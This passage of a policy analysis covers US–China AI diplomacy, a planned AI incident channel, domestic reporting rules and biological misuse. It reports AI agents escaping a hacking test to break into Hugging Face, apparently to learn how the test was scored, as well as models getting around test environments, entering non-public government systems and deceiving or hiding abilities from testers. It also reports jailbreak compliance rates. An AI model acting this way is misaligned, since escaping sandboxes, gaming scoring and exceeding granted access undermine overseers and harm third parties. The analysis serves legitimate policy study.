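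At the White House on 24 September, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). The two governments agreed to set up a line for reporting AI incidents, but two days later Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out combining efforts with China, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (Al Jazeera, *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). At another event that month, he argued that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

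In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump again opposed global rules for AI, while Xi again asked for the United States and China to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

Forlini wrote that both leaders had rejected a slowdown. In practice they had, but their positions differed. Trump opposed both limits on American companies and cooperation with China. Chinese officials asked for safeguards and cooperation, and objected to a plan that would keep America ahead. Xi gave up nothing by calling for coordination, though. As long as Trump was sure to refuse, Xi did not have to say what limits China would accept.

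### What the refusal proves

An analyst who gave China a 10% chance of limiting training should hardly have changed that estimate in September. Suppose, again for illustration, that a government willing to accept fair limits would have refused Amodei's plan 90% of the time, and an unwilling one 98% of the time. The refusal would then lower the estimate from 10% to about 9%.

Both kinds of government had good reasons to refuse. The plan came from an executive whose company competes with Chinese developers and who could not make commitments for the United States. It was designed to preserve an American lead. Trump had already said no, so China would have been accepting a limit that the United States had rejected.

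An offer tests whether Beijing is sincere only if a sincere Beijing would accept it and an insincere one would refuse. Very generous offers fail this test, as do offers that are one-sided in Washington's favor. If Washington promised to stop training and lift its chip controls without asking for inspections, an insincere Beijing would accept, buy the chips and keep training.

A more informative offer would come from the US government and set the same ceiling on training for both countries. It would include no new chip controls, and no relief from the existing ones until inspections had begun. Inspectors would need access to laboratories in both countries and to the data centres abroad where Chinese companies train models. Chinese leaders would have a reason to accept foreign inspectors if they feared losing control of AI, whereas if they only wanted to hold America back, they would probably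 agree in principle and then argue about inspections for years.

MIRI's draft treaty comes close to such an offer. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI acknowledges that the treaty would give up America's technological lead, could leak sensitive information through verification, and would impose costs on industry and financial markets. These drawbacks would make the offer hard for Beijing to dismiss as a trick, but they also make it unlikely that any American president would propose it soon.

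Beijing might turn down even a fair offer of limits it wants if it doubts that the United States would keep the agreement, so a refusal would not necessarily show that it opposes them. Graylin's Chinese contacts had that doubt, though they were willing to cooperate. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which they described as an easy way to show good faith. Graylin and colleagues include a proposal to try this with a few companies, on conditions, because Washington could reverse it. They also include the sceptics' objection that removing companies from the lists would give China real capability in exchange for goodwill.

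Chinese leaders might accept a slowdown mainly to restrain America, so their acceptance would not prove that they feared losing control of AI. Their motive matters less for predicting what China will do than whether inspectors can check that it has complied.

### The gap in models and the gap in chips

*As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the best American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, led the best Chinese one, Dola-Seed 2.0, by 39 points, or 2.7%, in Stanford University's AI Index. Companies in both countries have released stronger models since, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later ranked close to the top. Public rankings leave out any stronger models that companies keep in-house, so they could understate either country's position.

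Estimates of where the AI race is heading vary widely. Trump says America is leading "by a lot", while Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told CNBC that China could catch up as soon as this year. Global Times reported Delangue's comment with evident approval.

The gap in chips is much wider. An analysis that Anthropic cited in a policy paper put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027, according to The Decoder. Anthropic was arguing for tighter export controls and had a reason to choose a striking figure. The comparison also leaves out the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies already use. Still, the comparison suggests that China cannot soon replace those chips with its own.

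Graylin describes the shortage as a problem Chinese laboratories now manage rather than a crisis. Huawei links as many as 8,192 of its weaker chips into a single system, which helps with training but does much less to reduce the cost of running a model. Graylin's contacts thought China was about five years from having usable versions of the most advanced chipmaking machines. Chinese chips will match Nvidia's H200, an older design, in 2028, according to American congressional projections. Graylin judges that the export controls hurt Chinese companies and that their workarounds are imperfect.

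China has therefore kept close to the frontier partly by using computing power that Washington could try to take away. The News International reports that some analysts already see export controls as a slowdown that America imposes on China. Chinese leaders may see little reason to accept a second one. But easing the export controls could also be the most valuable concession Washington can offer.

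American supporters of export controls expect them to help diplomacy. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if the United States has a secure advantage in computing power. Graylin heard the reverse in Shanghai, where people named export controls and sanctions lists as their main grievance. The September replies fit Graylin's account better, though Anthropic's argument, which is about a future in which China has fallen further behind, hasn't been tested.

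### Who would gain from a freeze

The country in second place has the most to gain from a freeze that binds the leader, because a leader that has stopped is easier to catch. This complicates the most common argument against expecting China to slow down, which is that stopping hurts the second-place country most. On that argument, it would give up its chance to catch up, and a rival that already had stronger AI could keep its advantage for good.

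Which argument applies depends on the kind of limit. Suppose, for illustration, that American companies are six months ahead at the current pace.

| Limit on both countries | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| Each stops at its present level | It lasts as long as the freeze |
| Both progress at half the speed | China needs 12 months, not six, to reach today's American level |
| Both may advance to the same ceiling | It disappears once China reaches the ceiling |

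If China ever joined Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress, the result would resemble the half-speed case. China would be no further behind in capability, but it would stay behind for longer. A common ceiling would suit China far better, as would an equal cap on the size of training runs, which would reduce the value of America's extra chips.

Beijing's interest in a freeze also depends on whether it expects to catch up. If Chinese leaders believe Delangue, they would expect a freeze to stop them just before they drew level. If they believe the figures on Huawei, they would expect to fall further behind without one. Chipmakers could also keep working while AI developers waited, so China might come out of a two-year freeze with much better chips. Washington would therefore be wary of a freeze that didn't cover chipmaking.

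Bauschard also raises a more worrying scenario, from a 2025 report by the research group FP Analytics. If Beijing thought America was about to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, it might act against Taiwan or try to disrupt American AI first. The scenario is speculative, but a leadership with that fear would have a strong reason to want a limit on both sides.

The commercial incentives are also mixed. Chinese developers rely on foreign customers for growth, and Global Times counts more than 10 billion downloads of the country's open-source models. Developers would lose customers if they fell behind, but they might gain some if both countries froze development, because Chinese models are often cheaper and customers would have less reason to pay extra for American models that had stopped improving. Washington has considered banning Chinese models, which would take away part of this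 business whether or not anyone slowed down. Fortune (2026) reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly opposed a ban in July and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made clear he did not support one either.

### Whether China would slow second

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Eli Lifland (2026) argues that America should pause first. His group, the AI Futures Project, thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slowdown, far more than America's lead over China allows, so the two countries will probably need an agreement. The group wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate. If China kept racing, American companies would resume development, as slowly as they could without losing the race.

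There is some evidence that this could work. The main Chinese objections in September were to American motives, and Washington would be harder to accuse of a commercial trick if it stopped its own companies. Sheehan and Zhuang found that some influential members of China's AI policy community were privately interested in pacing. Xi has asked Washington to coordinate on safety and would be under pressure to respond if it did. Liu Shengyu's reason for continuing to work was that everyone else would, which would no longer be true if they stopped.

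Chinese AI development might also slow without a decision from Beijing. According to The Decoder, Anthropic believes Chinese laboratories stay near the frontier partly by using smuggled chips and foreign data centres and by systematically copying from American models. If American models stopped improving, those laboratories would have nothing new to copy. China's government denies that its companies copy on an industrial scale, and if it is right, an American pause would affect them much less.

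The evidence against a Chinese slowdown is stronger. No Chinese official is known to have said that China would match an American pause. The gap is only a few percentage points, so Chinese companies could take the lead within months if they kept working during an American pause, and the government has treated catching up as a national goal for years. In 2023, when Chinese models were behind, the CAC had the chance to slow training but backed down. Soon after the employees' petition, Hajdari wrote that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down.

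Beijing would also struggle to confirm that America had stopped. A laboratory can cancel a product launch and continue the research privately. Amodei's inside evaluators would be American, so they would reassure Chinese officials only if those officials trusted them. Graylin's contacts did not trust Washington to keep even a signed agreement, and a pause without one would be easier to reverse.

China would therefore probably not slow down just because America did. It might well praise the pause and let its own companies continue. A Chinese slowdown would be more plausible if America paused for a fixed period and used that time to offer equal limits with inspections. A deadline would give Beijing a reason to answer before American companies started again, and would limit how far ahead China could get during the pause.

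Nothing American companies have volunteered so far is nearly enough to test this. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly stronger model to help build the next one, and Anthropic agreed to try 14 days. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if applied throughout the period of fastest progress, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continued would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Chinese officials would have little reason to treat such short delays as evidence that America was ready to slow down.

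## Cooperation with the United States on reporting AI incidents

In September 2026, the American and Chinese governments turned down limits on AI development but agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents. This incident channel is their most practical agreement on AI so far. By early December, however, they had not published rules for it or said which offices would run it.

### From Geneva to Shenzhen

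American and Chinese officials held their first government talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no publicly known second round before Joe Biden left office. When Biden and Xi met in Lima that November, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was easy to promise because neither country had announced any plan to give that decision to a machine, and neither offered the other a way to check.

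Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Beijing in May 2026 and agreed in general terms to talk about guardrails for AI. Fudan University (2026) credited their meeting with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework" for dialogue. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, however, called the promise of the newly announced channels uncertain. By July, officials were planning a formal AI dialogue. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators saw American interest in talks as a sign that Washington feared falling behind.

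On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York for talks on trade and AI (The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026)). China's commerce ministry described the AI part as the first such dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on a hotline or "incident line" for AI safety incidents (ifeng's *美财长：中美将在深圳继续讨论AI问题* (2026)). According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026), the dialogue was meant to reach a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control. TC260 had named the same danger in its new framework six days earlier.

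The Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Huxiu, 2026) suggests another origin for the New York talks. It retells a CNN report of 18 September about a near miss during that spring's conflict with Iran. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu notes that the talks opened two days after CNN's story but concedes that neither government has connected the two. The story can't have prompted the talks, because officials had been planning them since at least July, but it may have made an incident line easier to justify.

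The White House published the summit's results late on 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua published the Chinese version the next day in *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). Hours before the White House release, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) had still described a summit without a formal AI agreement in *Before the first AI crisis*.

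*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on AI, which are nearly identical. In the American version, the two countries "established" a dialogue that would next meet "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". In both versions, the countries agree to set up the incident channel but set no date for it and no duty to use it.

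The two texts also use different names for the technology. The White House wrote that both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", or SI, Trump's preferred term for AI, but the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. Although Trump means the same thing by both terms, an American official could later claim that the channel covers only the most advanced systems, while a Chinese official could claim that it covers any chatbot.

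On 28 September a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry whether the arrangement reflected America's narrower approach of safety alerts between particular parties, rather than the broad multilateral rules that China usually supports, according to *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026) from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Guo Jiakun replied that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI but that China was willing to keep talking with the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Beijing had evidently accepted a narrow, American-style arrangement while still seeking broader governance through the UN.

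In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the two sides expected to share ways of testing advanced models before release and to alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) noted that the plans contained no commitment to slow AI development.

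Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Trump listed "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The account doesn't mention the incident channel or the agreement on human involvement in military AI decisions, which Bessent called a major achievement of the trip. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then spoke only of major operations. An agreement limited to major operations would add much less to what Biden and Xi had already affirmed in Lima than one covering any military decision, which would apply to a great deal of modern warfare.

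There seems to be no public record of the November dialogue taking place. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not announced a date. A week later, the Chinese business outlet Caixin published *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) with a caption that still described the dialogue as due that month. Officials may have met quietly, or counted the conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. If the dialogue was delayed, the details of the incident channel probably were too. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster, cites a Chinese source close to the negotiations as saying that there was too little time in September for specifics, which would have to wait until November.

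### What a working channel needs

Before an official can use a phone line in an emergency, the United States and China have to settle at least six things, which is harder than setting up the line.

| To settle | Question | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What counts as an AI incident? | Nothing beyond the words "AI incidents" and "SI incidents" |
| Threshold | How bad must it be? | Bessent's word "serious" |
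| Sender and receiver | Which office calls which? | No named office on either side |
| Deadline | How soon must the first alert go out? | Bessent's expectation that it would be prompt |
| Content | What must the alert contain? | Nothing |
| Secrecy | What may the sender leave out? | Nothing |

Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noticed the first gaps the day after the announcement. Ten weeks later, officials had not publicly filled any of them, though they may have settled some in private. It would make sense to keep the staff and telephone numbers secret, but there is little reason to hide the definition or the threshold, because companies need to know both to report anything.

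The threshold for reporting an incident is probably the hardest term to agree on. Huxiu cites a British research group, CLTR, that recorded 306 cases of AI escaping control in July 2026, about ten a day. An official who received all of those would soon stop reading them. If the two governments had instead reported only incidents that killed people, they would have reported none of the well-known cases of 2026. They also disagree about who should judge whether an incident meets the threshold. According to Huxiu, China insists on reciprocity and doesn't want one side to define a serious threat to national security for both.

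Yuyuan Tantian wants China and the United States to agree on what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to include, and what happens to a side that fails to report. An American specialist would write a similar list. This is only a commentary, but it would be odd for a state-linked account to publish it if Beijing wanted the channel purely for show.

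Without such an agreement, China or the United States could mistake a technical accident for an attack, according to EconoTimes's summary of an article by Christopher LaRoche in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for giving notice and no common understanding of how to respond.

### The Hugging Face break-in as a test

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped during a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had ordered them to. The evaluation group METR later found that hundreds of agents had taken part, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The incident channel did not exist yet, but the case helps show how it might work.

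No government was monitoring the test, so OpenAI would have had to act first by calling a federal agency, most sensibly the one that handles cyberattacks on American networks. That agency would have told the channel's American staff, who would have called their Chinese counterparts, perhaps at the national computer emergency team under the CAC.

The first alert should have gone out within hours of OpenAI realising that its agents were attacking a real company, even though nobody could yet have explained why. It needed to report only that an American company's agents had escaped a test, that the American government had not sent them, and whether they were still running. It would also have described how to recognise their traffic and named someone to call. A second message could have confirmed that the agents had stopped. The explanation would have come much later, when METR published its findings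 in August.

Washington could reasonably have withheld details of the software flaws that the agents exploited, at least until someone had fixed them, and of the unreleased models.

The case mattered to China because Chinese developers distribute their open-weight models through Hugging Face. An intruder who altered those files could have harmed users in both countries. A Chinese security team that saw swarms of automated attacks from American servers might also have suspected an American intelligence agency. The Ministry of State Security would readily have suspected this, since its minister was warning about American hacking models by September.

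Washington might well have withheld the alert. Nobody was hurt, and Hugging Face is based in New York, so officials could have called the incident a domestic matter. They might also have hesitated to admit to a rival that an American laboratory had lost control of its agents.

Beijing would have faced a similar choice a month later, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around a British test environment. American officials were already threatening Moonshot with sanctions, and a Chinese alert would have given them another argument for them. British testers had found the problem, so Washington could have learned of it from Britain anyway. The channel would be most useful for accidents that outsiders can't see, which are also the easiest to hide.

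Some incidents mainly concern a third country. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed that in June one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health statistics during training and evaluation. Australia needed to know about this much more than China did, but a channel between the United States and China would not include Australia.

### What companies must report at home

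A government can't pass on an incident that it hasn't heard about, so the channel depends on each country's reporting laws.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| China's cybersecurity incident rules, from November 2025 | Serious harm to a network, its data or its services | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most other operators |
| China's vulnerability rule, from September 2021 | A security flaw in a company's own product | 2 days |
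| California's SB 53, from January 2026 | A "critical safety incident" involving a frontier model | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to start in January 2027 | A safety incident involving a frontier model | 72 hours |

China's reporting deadlines are much shorter than the 15 days California allows developers. Most companies have four hours to report a serious incident to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). For the gravest incidents, the province then has an hour to tell the national CAC, so Beijing could know within five hours.

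But the Chinese incident rules cover damage to networks. A company whose model attacked a bank would have to report any harm to the bank's systems that fell within the rules, but it would not have to report a model that hid its abilities from testers or left a sandbox without breaking anything. Officials would learn of such behaviour only if the company volunteered it or they asked. Many incidents that safety researchers care about would therefore never reach the Chinese side of the channel.

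California's law comes closer to the subject. It covers a loss of control that causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, nobody was injured, and the agents were in a test, though it measured their hacking skills, not their honesty. A company's lawyers could have argued in good faith that it did not have to report the incident to California.

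Even a clear case might not reach Beijing. California developers report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which may pass the information to the federal government but doesn't have to. Jerry McNerney, a California state senator, told Yuyuan Tantian that the federal government might be slow to cooperate with China and that California could take the first steps in building trust and rules. California can collect incident reports and compare its definitions with China's, but it can't speak for the American military or intelligence agencies, whose intentions Beijing would ask about first in a crisis.

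China's vulnerability rule requires companies to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry and bars them from giving undisclosed flaws to foreign organisations other than the maker of the affected product. A Chinese laboratory that discovered how its agent had broken into a foreign system might therefore break the law by explaining this directly to American officials. Chinese companies have reason to be careful. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud business found a dangerous flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, and told the American foundation that maintains it. The ministry suspended a partnership with the company for six months because it had not promptly told the ministry as well.

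American researchers have found that flaws reported under the rule can reach the Ministry of State Security, which could use them for spying before anyone fixes them. An American official reporting an unpatched flaw to China would have the same worry, so the two governments need to agree in advance on what an alert may leave out. Otherwise, a careful official would have to disclose too much or send nothing.

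### The Incidents at Sea Agreement and the unanswered hotlines

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships harassed each other at close range and sometimes collided. In May 1972 the two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, promising to keep clear of each other, stop simulating attacks on each other's ships and use agreed signals. They exchanged information about incidents through naval attachés and reviewed the record at an annual meeting.

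The agreement is a hopeful precedent because it worked between rivals who trusted each other very little. Both navies faced the same danger, and naval officers did most of the talking. The annual meetings continued after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in 1979. Kelly and colleagues argue similarly that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking about AI before their first crisis.

Some of the conditions that helped the navies don't hold for AI. Each crew could see the other ship, so neither side could easily deny that an incident had happened, whereas an AI company can keep an accident secret. Trade officials have negotiated the AI incident channel, while the American and Soviet navies negotiated for themselves. Bessent and He have enough authority to get an agreement, but they don't supervise AI laboratories, and a dispute over tariffs could easily interrupt their talks. The current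 trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

Nuclear accidents are a closer match in this respect. In April 1986 the Soviet government said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl disaster until Swedish monitors detected the radiation two days later. That September governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others of an accident if the radiation could cross a border and affect them. China and the United States both joined it. The same threshold would suit AI quite well, because each government could keep quiet about a contained accident but would have to report one that reached foreign networks. That might include the Hugging Face break-in, but not a laboratory's discovery that its model lies to testers.

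The record of crisis lines between Washington and Beijing is much worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, the American ambassador spent about 12 hours trying to reach Chinese officials. The two countries set up a direct line between their defence ministries in 2008. In August 2022, China cancelled several sets of military talks to protest against US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan. When American forces shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister refused to take a call from the American defence secretary. Kurt Campbell, who coordinated Asia policy in Biden's White House, complained that calls on the hotlines had gone unanswered.

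Poor staffing was only part of the reason. Chinese officials may not want to speak before the leadership has decided on a position, and refusing a call is a way to show anger. Some also think crisis lines make it safer for American forces to keep operating near China's coast. In September 2026 the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", according to Xinhua, which suggests that the existing lines do not work well.

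Chinese officials would probably be more willing to answer an American call about an AI incident than they have been to answer the military hotlines. In 2001 and 2023 the Americans were calling to discuss a confrontation, whereas an alert about escaped American agents would give Beijing useful information and an American admission of error. It is less clear that Chinese officials would ever call Washington about a Chinese model. If only the United States reported its mistakes, the channel probably wouldn't last, because American officials would soon ask why they were admitting them to a rival.

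Some evidence suggests that the talks can continue despite disputes. On 8 September, American agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of distillation, and He still came to New York 12 days later. On 16 November, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Xi still received Trump three days later. Huxiu argues that the negotiators deliberately kept chip controls out of the AI talks. A crisis over Taiwan would be a much harder test than either dispute.

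### What is plausible, and what it says about slowing

The two governments could name their contacts and make a test call within weeks. They could also agree on a one-page alert for incidents that have already crossed a border, including a standard sentence on whether the government was behind the incident. None of this would reveal a secret or slow a company down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, which would be a natural deadline.

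A shared scale of severity would take longer, perhaps a year or two. TC260's five grades of risk and California's definition of a critical incident would be obvious starting points. Fixed deadlines could follow once each country had a law requiring companies to report a model's dangerous behaviour as well as the damage it causes. Kyle Chan of Brookings told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but that distrust could hold it back. Methods for testing models before release, which Bessent has already mentioned, would suit such exchanges. Abiri would go further and use the next round to discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

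It's hard to imagine either government reporting accidents the other could not have discovered, or handing over the logs of an unreleased model. Yuyuan Tantian is right that a duty to report means little without consequences for ignoring it, but neither country would let the other decide whether it had broken the rules.

An agreement on all of the plausible measures would make a Chinese slowdown only slightly more likely. The analyst mentioned earlier, who gives China a 10% chance of limiting training, might assume that a government willing to do so would join an incident channel 95% of the time and an unwilling one 85% of the time. China's joining would then raise the estimate to about 11%. Unwilling governments gain nearly as much from the channel as willing ones, since both want to hear about a dangerous American model and neither has to give up a training run.

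Trump agreed to the same channel as Xi, and ruled out slowing AI development a day after the White House announced it. The agreement is no better evidence that Xi wants to slow down than that Trump does. The American and Soviet navies likewise kept building warships under the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which limited how captains behaved but not the size of the fleets.

If China alerted the United States about a Chinese model, it would expose one of its own companies to sanctions and embarrassment. Such an alert would therefore be good evidence that China's leaders take loss of control seriously, though not that they would slow frontier AI development.

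The channel could also affect Chinese leaders' beliefs about AI risk. The Fukushima accident, which led China to pause new reactors, was public, but Chinese officials will not learn of most AI accidents in American laboratories unless somebody tells them. A series of frank alerts might worry them more than Dario Amodei's writing does.

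## Cooperation with the United States on biological misuse

Biological misuse means using AI to help make or spread a harmful biological agent. China and the United States could cooperate against people who attempt it without either giving up its place in the AI race, so this should be easier to agree on than slowing AI development.

### A shared enemy, most of the time

In *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响*, a March 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, the centre's researcher Zheng Lefeng gives three reasons for optimism about cooperation. First, China and the United States face the same threat from terrorists and criminals. Second, the subject is fairly technical and less ideological than trade or military affairs. Third, the aim would be to restrict the most dangerous uses of AI while leaving each country free to develop it. Another reason, which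 Zheng doesn't mention, is that an outbreak in one country would probably reach the other.

In his collection with colleagues, Alvin Wang Graylin similarly judges that proposals about loss of control are unlikely to win support in China, but that joint work against bad actors in cyber, biology and chemistry may be more viable. However, his contacts close to the regulators paid little attention to such misuse, so Beijing may readily agree to a proposal on biology and then have few officials working on it.

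American and Chinese specialists already discuss the biological misuse of AI. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) draws on seven years of an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security and describes biological risk as a shared concern. In April 2026, scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao met in London and called on governments to act together against AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

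The weak point in this argument is that the person misusing AI may work for a government. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which working scientists, some with state support, used the company's models for work that could aid the development of biological weapons. In one case, a grant application suggested that the scientists were civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Anthropic did not name the countries or allege that anyone meant harm.

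A government can't treat the people it funds through grants as a third party. An article in Time argues that AI companies have focused on lone terrorists using viruses and neglected states and organised groups. Cooperation between Washington and Beijing would probably have the same bias, because neither government has any reason to protect lone attackers.

### Biological risk in Chinese texts

TC260 covered biological weapons in the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. Sheehan and Singer say the passage may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that training an AI model inevitably gives it some knowledge with military uses. TC260 warned that extremists and terrorists might obtain such knowledge through AI systems that look up documents, and it told developers to keep sensitive weapons data out of training.

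TC260 describes this danger as "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. So an official who warns about loss of control may be thinking of a terrorist using a chatbot rather than an AI system that disobeys people.

The same framework warns that open models make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposes only to assess more thoroughly how flaws spread from one model to others, a remedy Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying. TC260 has since promised to study guidelines for catastrophic risks, and those guidelines would be a natural place for a limit on biological capabilities.

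The government's arms control white paper of 27 November 2025 describes the risks involving AI and dual-use chemicals (those with both civilian and military uses) as "increasingly prominent", but its section on biological weapons doesn't mention AI. Concordia AI suggests that the government may have mentioned the chemical risks to draw attention to a workshop on AI and chemical safety that China had just co-hosted with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Chinese officials have mentioned AI-related biological risks elsewhere, so the omission doesn't show that they are unaware of them.

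China also has a binding law on biological dangers in general, the *Biosecurity Law* (2024). Article 8 prohibits organisations and individuals from endangering biosecurity. The law also makes organisations that work with biotechnology responsible for its safety, and requires the state to track important equipment and certain biological agents. Prosecutors could presumably use the law against someone who made a pathogen with AI's help, but it doesn't specify what AI developers should test for.

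The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021 set out ten voluntary principles for scientists, on matters such as research ethics, training and the publication of risky results. They are most useful here as a precedent for cooperation, because Tianjin University wrote them with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and an international network of science academies. They came out while the Chinese and American governments were quarrelling bitterly over COVID-19.

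Chinese testing and emergency procedures lag behind the warnings. CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, left biological risk out of its 58-page AI safety report of November 2025, although its president had publicly called such risks important. TC260's guidelines for AI emergencies, which *AI Safety in China #23* summarises, sort incidents into four severity levels but don't cover biological misuse either.

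### What published tests show

Most of the detailed public evidence is about American models. In April 2025, the American non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. In December 2025, RAND reported that three American models from 2024 had given fairly accurate guidance on work with a dangerous virus.

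Answering questions is easier than doing laboratory work. In a randomised trial in the summer of 2025, researchers gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. The results, published in February 2026, showed no meaningful difference in how many completed the core tasks (5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet-only group). But the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, and the models of late 2026 are much stronger than those in the trial.

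Developers have become less sure that their models can't help people develop biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired with advice from experts nominated by China and many other countries, states that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic says that its 2025 models were clearly not capable enough to help a sophisticated user, but that it can no longer give that assurance. It now restricts a wide range of biological questions on Claude Fable 5.

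Few published studies compare Chinese and American models on biology. The best is the July 2025 report by Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI. The testers could not rule out that most of the models had passed the yellow line, the report's early-warning threshold, for biological and chemical risks. This suggests that Chinese and American developers have the same problem.

Chinese and American models may differ more in their safeguards. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from both countries using a common technique for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. One of the two rival governments ran the test, and it covered harmful requests in general, so the gap on biology could be larger or smaller. DeepSeek has released newer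 models since.

The specialised models that scientists use to design proteins can be misused, as chatbots can. In 2025, researchers at Chinese universities, Stanford and Princeton tested the safety of such models with 429 known toxins and viral proteins. Their attacks succeeded up to 70% of the time in making a model reproduce a harmful protein's sequence or structure on a computer, which is far from making a weapon. The models tested included ESM3, an American model, and DPLM2, which researchers at China's ByteDance helped develop.

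According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026: Global Risks and Governance Implications* (2026), only 3% of the 375 biological AI tools surveyed have any safeguards. Of the best-performing tools, 23% have high potential for misuse, and 61.5% of those are fully open.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A scientist who designs a gene on a computer usually orders the physical DNA from a company. A company that screens orders compares each one with a database of dangerous sequences. If it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA, and reports the order to the authorities if it still has doubts. Screening works whichever AI model the customer used, including an open-weight model without safeguards.

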